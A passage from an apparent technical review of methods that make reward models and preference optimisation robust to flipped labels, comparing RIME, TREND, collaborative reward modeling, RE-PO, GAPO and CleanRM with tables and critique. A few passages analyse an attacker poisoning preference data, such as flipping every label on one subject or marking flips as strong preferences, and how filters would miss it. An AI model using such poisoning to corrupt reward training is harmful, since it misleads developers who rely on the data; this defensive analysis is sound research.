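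The other two terms come from a theorem. Suppose every comparison would have a loss of at most ρ under its correct label. The model then gives the correct label a probability of at least exp(−ρ) and the wrong label at most 1 − exp(−ρ). A flipped comparison therefore has a loss of at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)), or about −ln ρ + ρ/2 for small ρ. With ρ = 0.1, every flipped comparison has a loss above 2.35.

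This result is almost trivial when stated in margins. If every correct comparison has a margin of at least 2.25, every flipped one has a margin of at most −2.25. The theorem assumes the separation that the filter is meant to find. If the model ranks even one correct comparison wrongly, ρ exceeds 0.69 and the bound falls below ρ, so a threshold set at the bound would reject that comparison. In practice, RIME measures ρ only on comparisons it already treats as correct, which makes the rule partly circular.

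The upper threshold is 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. When the loss is above this, the model gives the label a probability below 0.001, and RIME trains on the reversed label. It leaves out comparisons whose loss falls between the two thresholds. A reversed comparison has a gradient weight below 0.001, so at first it has almost no effect, but it would counteract later changes that lowered its margin. With 30% of labels flipped, removing the reversal step lowered success on a button-pressing task from 80% to 51%, although the results varied widely across the five runs.

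Before the teacher gives any labels, the policy explores using an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and RIME warm-starts the reward model by training it to predict that reward. The reward model therefore doesn't start from random weights when the first labels arrive, and the policy loses less of what it has learned. The artificial reward doesn't depend on the task, so it cannot directly show which labels are wrong. Still, removing the warm start lowered the return from 741 to 457 on a walking task with 30% of labels flipped.

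Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated tasks at five error rates of up to 30%. The table shows averages over the error rates and ten runs. RIME builds on PEBBLE, which has no filter.

| Task | Measure | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | return | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah-run | return | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped-walk | return | 209 | 416 |
| Button-press | success | 50.1% | 85.7% |
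| Sweep-into | success | 19.1% | 52.0% |
| Hammer | success | 26.2% | 42.3% |

These averages don't show how many labels RIME needs. The researchers doubled the number of comparisons for error rates of 20% or more, and quadrupled it for Hammer at 30%. With 20,000 comparisons, RIME's success rate on Hammer fell from 46.5% at a 10% error rate to 1.8% at a 30% error rate, but with 80,000 comparisons it reached 58.5% at the higher error rate.

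A simpler filter achieved much of RIME's gain over PEBBLE. It drops the comparisons with the highest loss, gradually increasing the share dropped up to the true error rate. At a 30% error rate, adding this filter to PEBBLE raised the return on Quadruped-walk from 125 to 295, compared with 301 for RIME. On Button-press, it raised success from 22% to 74%, compared with 80% for RIME. RIME's lead was larger on Walker-walk and Hammer.

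Five students without robotics training labelled 100 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

RIME performs worse when errors depend on what the teacher is comparing. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with error rates of 10 to 40%. In some conditions, they flipped labels on pairs of similar movements or pairs with the closest predicted rewards. Methods without a filter outperformed RIME in most of their settings.

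Errors on near-ties are difficult for any loss-based filter. If the model's scores differ by d, reversing the label changes the loss by exactly d. When d is close to zero, the correct and flipped labels both have a loss of about 0.69, so a filter cannot separate them by loss. On the walking task, however, RIME did better with patterned errors that depended on the size of the robot's joint forces than with random errors.

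### TREND

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) extended co-teaching to three reward models for robot control. The models start from different weights and train on the data in different orders. In each batch, the first model selects the 60% of comparisons on which its own loss is lowest, and the second trains on them. The second selects for the third in the same way, and the third selects for the first.

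TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations to train the policy rather than the filter. The policy first learns to imitate them, then keeps an imitation loss during reinforcement learning. The demonstrations give the policy correct guidance that doesn't depend on the labels, and they lead it to produce more useful movements to compare.

TREND was tested on three tasks with 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped, using one demonstration for Button-press, two for Drawer-open and three for Hammer. At 40%, its policies succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. TREND outperformed RIME and other baselines with the same demonstrations by nearly 40 percentage points on Button-press, 60 on Drawer-open and 70 on Hammer.

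On Button-press with 40% of labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely. Selection by the three models raised success to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%, so TREND's success rates reflect both the demonstration and the reward filter. Hammer gives more direct evidence that it helps for the models to select data for one another in a cycle. There, having each reward model select its own data worked better than no filtering but worse than the cycle.

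With 40% of the labels flipped on Hammer, about 80% of the labels TREND used for training were correct, so it roughly halved the corruption rate. If it kept 60 of every 100 comparisons, about 48 of them were correct and 12 were flips. The 40 it dropped would then have included about 28 flips and 12 correct comparisons, or a fifth of all the correct labels.

Huang and colleagues also took labels from Gemini-1.5-Flash, a model that can interpret images. On Drawer-open, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. The success rate was about 20% without filtering, 40% with one demonstration and 90% with TREND. On the other two tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly. If half of the labels are wrong at random, they contain no information about which movement is better, so no filter could recover the preference.

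### Collaborative reward modeling

Collaborative reward modeling brings the exchange to language reward models. Zhang and colleagues train two models together and add a curriculum, which presents easy comparisons before difficult ones:

1. At the start of each epoch, sort the whole dataset by one model's margins, from largest to smallest.
2. Take a batch from the sorted data and compute both models' losses on it.
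3. For each model, select the fraction 1 − η of the batch with the lowest losses.
4. Update each model on the comparisons selected by the other.
5. After training, keep the model that does better on held-out comparisons and discard the other.

The retained fraction was 80% with either no added flips or 20% flips, and 70% with 40% flips. In the last case, even a perfect filter would leave 14% of the retained comparisons corrupted.

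For real data, Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing η using their calibration set, the relabelled 5% of the data. For the 161,000 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, this would mean about 8,000 new labels, enough to keep random sampling error to about one percentage point. Mistakes in the new labels are a bigger problem. If the true flip rate is 20% and the relabeller makes independent errors 10% of the time, the two sets of labels disagree on 26% of comparisons. The reported experiments used fixed values of η, so they don't test this procedure.

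The algorithm has no warm-up, so the curriculum's first sorting relies on scoring layers that have not yet learned anything. With two epochs of training, only the second sorting can reflect learned margins. If the batches follow the sorted order, flips should collect in the last ones. With 40% flips and perfect sorting, the final two-fifths of the batches would contain only flips, but the filter would still keep 70% of each batch. The curriculum must therefore do something other than make flips easier to remove within a batch. Zhang and colleagues argue that it keeps the two models at a similar level of ability.

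### Accuracy of the collaborative models

The table gives the same averages as in the comparison of robust losses.

| Training | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 72.56 | 67.82 | 62.83 |
| Collaborative reward modeling | 76.88 | 74.23 | 68.23 |

The collaborative method also beat all three robust losses, by at least 2.7 points at every flip rate. The suspected copying error in the ordinary model's 40% average hardly affects the result. Without the affected column, the collaborative method averages 67.3 and ordinary training averages 61.9.

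The collaborative method's lead was much smaller on held-out comparisons from the training datasets than on RewardBench. With 40% flips, it led by 1.1 points on HH-RLHF and 1.5 on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench, it led by 9.9 points after training on HH-RLHF and 8.8 after training on Skywork-Reward. The RewardBench lead also depends on how one combines the benchmark's four categories. The next table compares the lead in the reported overall score with the lead in a simple average of the categories. It omits the doubtful UltraFeedback result at 40% flips.

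| Training data and score | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reported overall | +11.1 | +10.4 | +9.9 |
| HH-RLHF, simple average | +5.0 | +3.9 | +1.5 |
| UltraFeedback, reported overall | +2.9 | +3.8 | – |
| UltraFeedback, simple average | +0.2 | −1.0 | – |
| Skywork-Reward, reported overall | +2.3 | +9.4 | +8.8 |
| Skywork-Reward, simple average | +1.8 | +6.5 | +5.3 |

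Most of the improvement came from reasoning. After training on HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels flipped, the method scored 86.2% on reasoning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. On difficult chat comparisons, it scored 34.9% and the ordinary model 44.1%, both worse than guessing. No fixed weighting of the four categories can produce both reported overall scores, so the overall score must also depend on something else. The reported overall gain of 9.9 points therefore needs some caution.

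After training on UltraFeedback, the collaborative model scored much lower on safety than the ordinary one. The scores were 57.3% and 76.5% with 20% flips, and 56.3% and 68.7% without added flips. This is possibly because UltraFeedback mostly rewards helpful answers, so a correct label that favours a refusal looks like an exception and the filter removes it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

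Gains were also smaller on two other benchmarks, RMB and RM-Bench, than on RewardBench overall. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, the collaborative method beat ordinary training by 3.5 points on RMB's harmlessness test, 4.0 on its helpfulness test, and 1.3 on RM-Bench.

### Evidence of self-confirmation

To find out which parts of the method matter, Zhang and colleagues trained several variants on HH-RLHF. The table gives their overall RewardBench scores.

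| Training | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| One model filtering for itself | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| Curriculum without filtering | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| Exchange without curriculum | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| Full method | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

A model that filtered its own data did better than one trained ordinarily but worse than every other variant. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to self-confirmation, in which the data a model selects reinforces its own errors.

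The paper leaves unclear whether the self-filtering model also used the curriculum, which affects how strong this evidence is. If it did, adding the self-filter lowered the 40% score from 71.50 to 67.56, so self-selection was worse than no selection. If it didn't, self-selection improved on ordinary training by 3.1 points, and exchanging selections added another 4.7. Either way, selection by a second model worked better than self-selection, as it did for TREND on Hammer.

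These scores fit the explanation but don't test it directly. A direct test would track how many flips each variant keeps during training and whether the self-filtering model keeps the same ones. The final models also differ only modestly in how well they rank flips. Of the 40% of comparisons with the highest loss, 83% were flips for the collaborative model and 78% for the ordinary one.

The method's lead on HH-RLHF was also slightly larger without added flips than with 40%, so much of the gain must come from something other than removing them. The filter may remove natural errors, or training on easier comparisons may help by itself. The Skywork-Reward results are better evidence that the method protects against added flips, because its overall lead there grew from 2.3 points without them to about 9 with them.

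The fraction of each batch dropped had a large and uneven effect on RewardBench scores. With 40% flips, dropping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% gave scores of 69.8, 73.6, 74.4 and 69.8. Dropping 40% instead of 20% lowered the score by almost five points with 20% flips, but by only 1.5 points with no added flips. Part of this unevenness may be chance. The curriculum had a more consistent effect, adding between 2.1 and 2.6 points at all three flip rates.

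Two further controls tested whether the benefit came simply from using two models or more computation. The first was an ensemble, which combined two independently trained reward models and scored 68.8 on RewardBench. The two collaborative models scored 76.4 and 77.6 individually. The second compared two collaborative Qwen models of 3 billion parameters each with a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

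| Training | RewardBench | Computation | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 3B model | 69.79 | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| One 7B model | 72.96 | 2.33× | 2.33× | 2.40× |
| Two collaborative 3B models | 77.22 | 2.60× | 2.00× | 2.20× |

The collaborative pair used about 12% more computation than the larger model but scored 4.3 points higher, so extra size or a second model alone probably doesn't explain the gain. However, the baseline scores in both comparisons match those from the runs without added label flips, so the controls don't show that the exchange is what protects a reward model when 40% of the labels are wrong.

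The procedure is to select one model of the collaborative pair on held-out data, but in the published results without added flips, the main RewardBench score comes from one model and the RMB and RM-Bench scores come from the other. The two models differ by only 1.2 points on RewardBench.

### When peers stop correcting each other

Exchanging selections can slow self-confirmation without preventing it. If the first model has fitted a flipped comparison and selects it for the second, the second trains on it, its loss on that comparison falls, and it may then select the same comparison for the first. In TREND's cycle, the error returns after three steps instead of two. The exchange breaks this loop only if the next model has learned enough from other comparisons to reject the flipped one.

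The models therefore need to make different mistakes. Suppose each of two models has fitted 20% of the flips. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of the flips have a low loss under both. If they make the same mistakes, 20% do, and the exchange protects no better than self-selection.

The two networks in co-teaching tend to become more alike as they train. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of networks on MNIST with co-teaching and found that the two networks' predictions gradually converged. Co-teaching then worked much like a single network selecting its own data. In their alternative, Co-teaching+, the networks exchange low-loss examples chosen only from those on which their predictions differ. It outperformed co-teaching in their experiments on images and news articles.

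This remedy may not suit reward models, because a comparison has only two possible winners. If two reward models rank a pair differently, exactly one of them agrees with the label. Since each model selects low-loss pairs for the other, each would train mostly on labels that contradict its own ranking, including any flipped labels its peer had fitted. Yu and colleagues tested only classifiers with several classes, so this problem remains a prediction.

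Reward models also start more alike than the networks in the original co-teaching experiments, which had entirely different random weights. Two collaborative models built on the same Llama network share their pretraining, their training data and the order of the batches. They probably differ initially only in the small new layer that produces the score.

Zhang and colleagues combined models from different families, but apparently without adding flips to the data. A Llama and a Qwen model, each with 3 billion parameters, scored 78.8 as a pair, compared with 77.6 for two Llamas and 77.2 for two Qwens. A larger mixed pair scored 85.1, while the corresponding unmixed pairs scored 81.2 and 86.2. Mixing families brought little consistent benefit on these data, and the results don't show whether it would help the models identify flipped comparisons for each other.

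Using peers of different sizes may not provide much independence either. When Verhoeven and colleagues repeated their experiment with a larger Llama model, its fit to individual comparisons correlated strongly with the smaller model's, both on comparisons used in training and on unseen ones. The reward models also learned shortcuts. In a dataset with responses from 21 language models, they favoured the style of particular models and did much worse on unseen comparisons in which people had preferred a less favoured one. Two peers trained on such data would probably both reject some correct labels that go against the shortcut and accept flipped labels that support it. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't train peers to select data for each other.

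The same reasoning applies to other systematic errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises loss-based selection for assuming that noise is uniform across comparisons. In the earlier example of an attacker who reverses every label on one subject, the flipped labels would soon have low losses under both models. If a developer later added correct labels on that subject, they would look like the errors unless they outnumbered the flipped ones.

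The calibration set could expose such an attack if the developer calculated the error rate for each subject as well as overall. If the attacked subject made up 5% of HH-RLHF, about 400 of the 8,000 relabelled comparisons would concern it, and nearly all of their original labels would be wrong, so the subject's error rate would make the attack obvious.

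## Margins, soft labels and reweighting

Trimming and small-loss selection either train on a comparison or leave it out. A developer can also keep every comparison and adjust its weight, soften its label, or change how large a score difference the model has to reach. Many methods base this adjustment on a "margin", but papers use the word for three quantities. The first is the margin m defined earlier, which is the score gap from the model being trained. The second is the gap μ that a separate model or a group of models gives to the same two responses. The third is the preference strength k that annotators reported, for example 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better".

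Suppose that annotators correctly marked one response as much better and that the models agree with them. If someone then swaps the label, the three quantities change as follows:

| Quantity | Correct label | After a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of the model in training, m | +2 | −2 |
| Gap of a separate model or ensemble, μ | +2 | −2 |
| Strength stated by annotators, k | 3 | 3 |

A rule that downweights comparisons with a negative m or μ can therefore limit the influence of a flip, but a rule based on k cannot respond to one. The gap m changes during training and turns positive once the model has memorised the flip. The gap μ stays fixed, so later memorisation doesn't affect it, but it is only as reliable as the models and data used to compute it.

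### Preference strength from an ensemble

The ensemble approach comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, which trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. It defined a comparison's preference strength as its mean margin across the ten models. About a quarter of the training comparisons had a negative mean margin, even though all ten models had trained on them.

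The researchers also calculated how much the ten margins varied. For a pair of answers about how to study for a test, the margins had a mean of −5.86 and a standard deviation of 0.75. None of ten values can lie more than three standard deviations from their mean, so all ten margins were negative and every model disagreed with the label. For two similar questions about a running routine, the mean was 0.003.

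The researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation set to check whether a low strength indicates a wrong label. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 comparisons with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. A strongly negative strength is therefore good evidence of a wrong label, but a slightly negative one is not.

They then split the training data into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on the validation set, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups made them useful for training. This experiment is weaker evidence than GPT-4's labels, because the labels in the lowest groups contradict the ensemble by construction. A model trained on them learns roughly the opposite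 of what the ensemble learned, and reversing the labels makes it imitate the ensemble.

The best treatment depended on the group. For the lowest 10%, reversing the labels reduced the harm, and so did softening them. Soft labels apply label smoothing to selected comparisons instead of the whole dataset. After the labels in this group were reversed, soft labels and an added margin worked better together than either did alone. In the 30–40% band, where the two responses are nearly tied, an added margin helped slightly. Soft labels had almost no effect there, probably because smoothing mainly restrains confident predictions, which are rare on near-ties. Soft labels helped with the strongest 10%, where the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose.

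The added margin changes the loss from ℓ(m) to ℓ(m − μ), so the model has to exceed the ensemble's gap before the loss becomes small. (The published formula puts μ outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, presumably a misprint.) The gradient weight becomes σ(μ − m). When m and μ are both 3, the weight rises from 0.047 to 0.5, so a comparison that the model has already learned keeps pushing the scores apart. When both are −3, the weight falls from 0.953 to 0.5, so a negative μ works like an offset in R3M, except that the ensemble determines its size.

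Adding a margin doesn't cancel the effect of flips, however. In a large group of similar comparisons with 20% random flips, ordinary training gives a score difference of 1.39. An ensemble trained this way would assign a μ of 1.39 to correct labels and −1.39 to flipped ones. Training with these margins gives a score difference of 2.77, which raises the predicted probability from 0.80 to 0.94. This helps if nearly everyone prefers the same response, but it exaggerates a real 80–20 split.

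The researchers also trained models on the full dataset and tested them against three sets of labels: the original labels, GPT-4's, and those on which both agreed. On the original labels, the ordinary model and the model with only an added margin scored highest, although their accuracy peaked at about 4,500 steps and then declined. On the other two sets, their accuracy fluctuated, while models trained with reversed or softened labels were more stable. The original validation labels probably contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so a model that has learned those errors would score higher on them.

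An ensemble, like a pair of co-taught models, cannot correct an error that all its members have learned, for example from an attack that reverses every label on one subject. It could even reverse correct labels that the developer added later.

### Strength stated by annotators

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected preference strengths directly from people. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and they could not declare a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements. They dropped pairs on which even these three differed widely or averaged close to zero, which left 6,766 training comparisons. They then compared three losses for explicit reward models:

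- The plain Bradley–Terry loss is ℓ(m).
- The margin loss, which the developers of Llama 2 introduced, is ℓ(m − k).
- The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues propose, is k·ℓ(m).

One of their numerical examples is a comparison that annotators marked "much better" (k = 3) but that the model ranks incorrectly (m = −3). The table gives its loss and gradient weight, and the gradient weight it would have had if the model had ranked it correctly.

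| Loss function | Loss at m = −3 | Gradient weight at m = −3 | Gradient weight at m = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 9.15 | 2.86 | 0.14 |

At m = −3, the margin loss is almost twice the plain loss, but its gradient is only slightly larger because the gradient weight cannot exceed 1. The margin loss mainly affects comparisons that the model already ranks correctly. The scaled loss triples the gradient at every margin.

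Reward models built on Llama-3.1-70B scored 91.5 on RewardBench with the plain loss, 91.5 with the margin loss and 92.7 with the scaled loss. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. Part of these differences may be luck, because the researchers selected learning rates and checkpoints by their RewardBench scores. Filtering the data mattered about as much as the choice of loss, since keeping the pairs on which annotators differed widely lowered the best score from 93.7 to 92.7.

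Wang and colleagues did not add flips, but they argue that the scaled loss should be more robust to annotation errors because people make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones. If, for example, the three strengths are equally common and annotators mislabel 25% of slight preferences, 10% of moderate ones and 3% of strong ones, then 12.7% of all labels are wrong, but those errors receive only 9% of the total weight under the scaled loss.

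This argument doesn't apply to an attacker, who can mark every flip as a strong preference. Consider a group of similar comparisons in which all the honest labels express slight preferences and all the flips claim strong ones. Flips reverse the learned preference once they exceed 50% of the group with the plain loss, about 43% with the margin loss, and 25% with the scaled loss, which gives each flip three times the weight of an honest label. An attacker working as a single annotator would find this difficult in HelpSteer2-Preference, because the researchers discarded outlying judgements, but that wouldn't stop someone who edited the finished file.

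### Adaptive margins from the reward model

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives a margin from the reward model itself, so it needs no ensemble or stated preference strengths. The method is for explicit reward models that judge how well an AI plays a fictional or real character. A reward model built on a language model can still estimate how probable a text is if it keeps its original output layer. The adaptive margin M is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss is ℓ(m − M). A small extra loss term trains the model to generate the preferred responses, to preserve its ability to estimate these probabilities.

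A flip reverses the signs of both M and μ. For a flip with m = −1 and M = −2, the gradient weight is 0.27, compared with 0.73 under the plain loss. But M helps only if the language model assigns a higher probability to the better response. Otherwise, M increases the weight of flipped labels and reduces that of correct ones. Length can also distort M, because the published formula sums the log-probabilities of all tokens, which makes long responses less probable regardless of their quality.

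Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled comparisons for each of two qualities. The adaptive margin and the extra term together raised accuracy from 56.5% to 68.6% for consistency with the character's background, and from 55.1% to 66.4% for the character's attractiveness. The margin alone raised accuracy to 65.0% and 61.5%. The gains are large, but the ordinary models were a weak baseline, with accuracies of only 50.8% and 52.0% on characters outside the training data. The labels contained no added flips, so the gains may come from better use of a small dataset rather than resistance to errors.

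### RE-PO: estimating whether each label is correct

RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, estimates the probability that each label is correct. Let p = σ(m) be the probability that the model gives to the stated preference, and let η be the annotator's reliability, meaning the share of their labels that are correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this particular label is correct is

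w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

For an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 and a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.1, w is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. RE-PO then trains on both possible labels, weighted by these probabilities:

w·ℓ(m) + (1 − w)·ℓ(−m).

The net gradient weight is w − p, which is 0.21 in the example. The ordinary loss would give 0.90.

The reliabilities are also unknown, so RE-PO estimates them with expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first step calculates w for every comparison from the current model and reliabilities. The second trains the model with these values and sets each annotator's η to the average w of their labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues run both steps on each batch and move η only a tenth of the way towards the batch average.

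When RE-PO calculates w for an annotator with a reliability above one half, w is always greater than p, so even a comparison with w close to zero still pulls weakly towards its stated label. The RE-PO paper instead explains the method's robustness by saying that when w is close to zero, the second term dominates the loss and turns the update towards the opposite preference. That reversal happens only if the annotator's estimated reliability falls below one half, in which case the labels of someone who usually picks the worse response become useful evidence. The difference w − p is exactly the gradient weight of the noisy-label likelihood described earlier, with ε = 1 − η. RE-PO adds a way to estimate the error rate during training, separately for each annotator.

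Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates recover an annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences and are not all one half. In practice, the model learns from the same labels whose reliability it helps to estimate. If it memorises flipped labels, p approaches 1 for them, w does too, and the annotator appears more reliable than they are. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. But in a test with a 500-million-parameter model and added noise, the estimates stayed close to the reliability measured against GPT-4o's labels.

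A single reliability value for each annotator also cannot show that someone's errors all concern one subject, or distinguish a careless annotator from one with unusual tastes. In MultiPref, RE-PO rated most of the 227 annotators as highly reliable and a smaller group as clearly less reliable. Many disagreements in that dataset are about matters such as verbosity, so some people in the smaller group may have had different preferences.

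RE-PO was benchmarked only on DPO and three similar methods that train the policy directly, not on explicit reward models. The main experiments used comparisons built from UltraFeedback prompts, with no added flips and a single η for the whole dataset. Cao and colleagues measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test that can adjust for response length. With this adjustment, RE-PO's win rates were 1.3 to 7.0 points higher than those of the standard methods in all eight combinations of method and model. Label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the eight.

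The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5% for DPO with Mistral-7B, required a starting reliability of 0.9; with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the win rate was about 31%. On MultiPref, with a separate reliability for each annotator, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. Because the comparison was with ordinary DPO, these gains could come from the shape of the loss as well as from the separate reliabilities.

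### GAPO: less weight for brittle margins

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, base a comparison's weight on how easily its margin shrinks, not on how large it is. Their method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), extends SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. GAPO processes each batch as follows:

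1. Find the direction in which a change to the parameters would lower the batch's average margin fastest.
2. Move the parameters a small distance in that direction and measure every margin again.
3. Restore the parameters and give each comparison a weight of βσ(γ − βΓ), where Γ is the drop in its margin and β and γ are constants.

A comparison whose margin drops sharply counts as brittle and has less influence on the update. Each training step takes about twice as long as under SimPO because of the extra measurements.

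It isn't obvious why brittleness should identify flips. Swapping a label reverses the sign of the margin for any parameters, so for a fixed step, a drop of Γ becomes a rise of the same size, and the flip would get more weight than the correct label. But each comparison also influences the step's direction through the batch average, and this contribution lowers the comparison's own margin whether or not the label is flipped.

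A comparison's own contribution to its batch's direction may be large enough to matter. Cho and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients of 1,984 margins and their batch's direction, and found a median of 0.084. Each batch had 64 comparisons, so if their gradients were perpendicular and equally long, each comparison's own contribution would produce a cosine of 1/√64, or 0.125. Γ may therefore largely reflect the size of a comparison's own gradient, much like the impact score that Yang and colleagues use for trimming. The top fifth of comparisons by estimated Γ and the top fifth by gradient size overlapped by 86%. Gradient size doesn't explain all of GAPO's benefit, though. Weighting by it alone raised SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.4 points, while GAPO raised it by 3.6.

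Cho and colleagues tested whether GAPO gives flips less weight by flipping 20% of the labels at random and tracking 2,000 comparisons. After one epoch, flips made up 30.1% of the fifth with the lowest weights and 16.9% of the fifth with the highest. If 20% of the tracked comparisons were flips, they made up about 18% of the remaining three fifths. GAPO therefore gives some flips low weights, but about 70% of the comparisons in the lowest fifth were unflipped. On average, a flip had 16.9% less weight than an unflipped comparison, which lowers the flips' share of the total weight from 20% to about 17%.

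The researchers also trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on HH-RLHF and measured how often the policy's implicit reward ranked test comparisons correctly. They flipped labels either at random or by response length. Flipping by length created a bias towards shorter answers. Dr. DPO is an existing variant of DPO designed for noisy comparisons. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Flipped labels | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
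|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10%, random | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| 20%, random | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| 30%, random | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| 40%, random | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| 10%, length-based | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20%, length-based | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30%, length-based | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40%, length-based | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

GAPO was the most accurate method at every rate of random flips, but it was no more resistant to them than DPO. Between 0% and 40% flips, its accuracy fell by 7.0 points and DPO's by 6.3. The pattern was similar for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where GAPO's win rate was 3.6 points above SimPO's without added flips and 2.7 points above with 20% random flips. Most of GAPO's advantage therefore doesn't depend on added noise.

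Length-based flips reduced accuracy much more. GAPO did far better than DPO when 10% of the labels were flipped, and far better than Dr. DPO at 20% and above. At 40%, GAPO and DPO both scored 52.0%, barely better than guessing, while Dr. DPO usually preferred the wrong response. DPO's accuracy was higher with 20% length-based flips than with 10%, which suggests that differences of two or three points in this table may be due to chance.

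## Trusted labels and distribution matching

Most of the methods described so far judge a label with a model trained on the same labels. This is circular, and more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Suppose that 70% of the labels in a large group of similar comparisons favour one response. People could prefer that response 70% of the time, with no labels flipped, or 90% of the time, with a quarter of the labels flipped (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7). The labels look the same in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires outside information. This can come from a small set of labels that the developer trusts, or from an assumption about the data, such as that similar responses deserve similar labels.

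In theory, a trusted set is enough. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, calculate the weights that would undo the flips. If η is the true share of people who prefer a response and q is its share of the observed labels, training recovers η when the labels in its favour get

[η/(1 − η)] · [(1 − q)/q]

times the weight of the opposing labels. This ratio is 1 in the first case above and about 3.9 in the second. Choosing the weights that give the lowest loss on trusted comparisons leads to the right ratio, given unlimited data and a fully flexible model. Qu and colleagues derive this for DPO, but the argument uses only the Bradley–Terry loss, so it also holds for explicit reward models. It assumes that every kind of comparison has some chance of entering the trusted set. The set may contain too many coding questions,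 but it may not leave out a subject altogether.

### CleanRM: an error rate for each response

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a few trusted labels to estimate how often the other labels are wrong. Their examples are single responses labelled good (1) or bad (0), not comparisons. For each response, a small network predicts μ, the probability that a good response carries the label 0, and ν, the probability that a bad one carries the label 1. The method has five steps:

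1. Predict μ and ν for every response with an untrusted label.
2. Turn each observed label r into a recovered label, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
3. Measure how far the responses and their recovered labels differ, as a group, from the trusted ones.
4. Adjust the network to reduce this difference, and repeat from step 1.
5. Train the reward model with a loss that corrects for the final error rates.

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 1.14 and an observed 0 becomes −0.29. Averaged over the label noise, the adjusted label is exactly 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one.

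Step 3 uses optimal transport, which measures how different two collections are. Every item in the first collection holds an equal amount of mass, and a transport plan states how much of it moves to each item in the second. The plan must empty every item in the first collection and fill every item in the second. Moving mass between two items has a higher cost the less alike they are, and the distance between the collections is the lowest total cost of any plan. CleanRM computes the cost for each pair of items as the difference between their labels plus the squared distance between their responses, as encoded by a language model. Suppose the recovered labels are good for a cooking answer and bad for a legal answer, while the trusted labels for similar answers are the reverse. Both collections contain one good and one bad label, so their totals match. But any transport plan has to pair either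 unlike labels or unlike answers, so its cost is high.

The loss in step 5 extends the unbiased loss of Chowdhury and colleagues to separate error rates, μ and ν. The two losses are identical when μ and ν both equal ε. Both losses are unbounded below and amplify sampling error.

Pan and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if the error rates are correct. Their second theorem, that the estimated rates approach the true ones, requires μ + ν to be below 1 and trusted examples of both good and bad responses to lie close to every response in the noisy data. A few thousand trusted labels can meet the second condition only roughly. The proof also idealises the method by replacing each recovered label with its average over the possible flips. The actual procedure has one label per response, so even with the correct rates it would compare values such as 1.14 and −0.29 with trusted labels of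 1 and 0.

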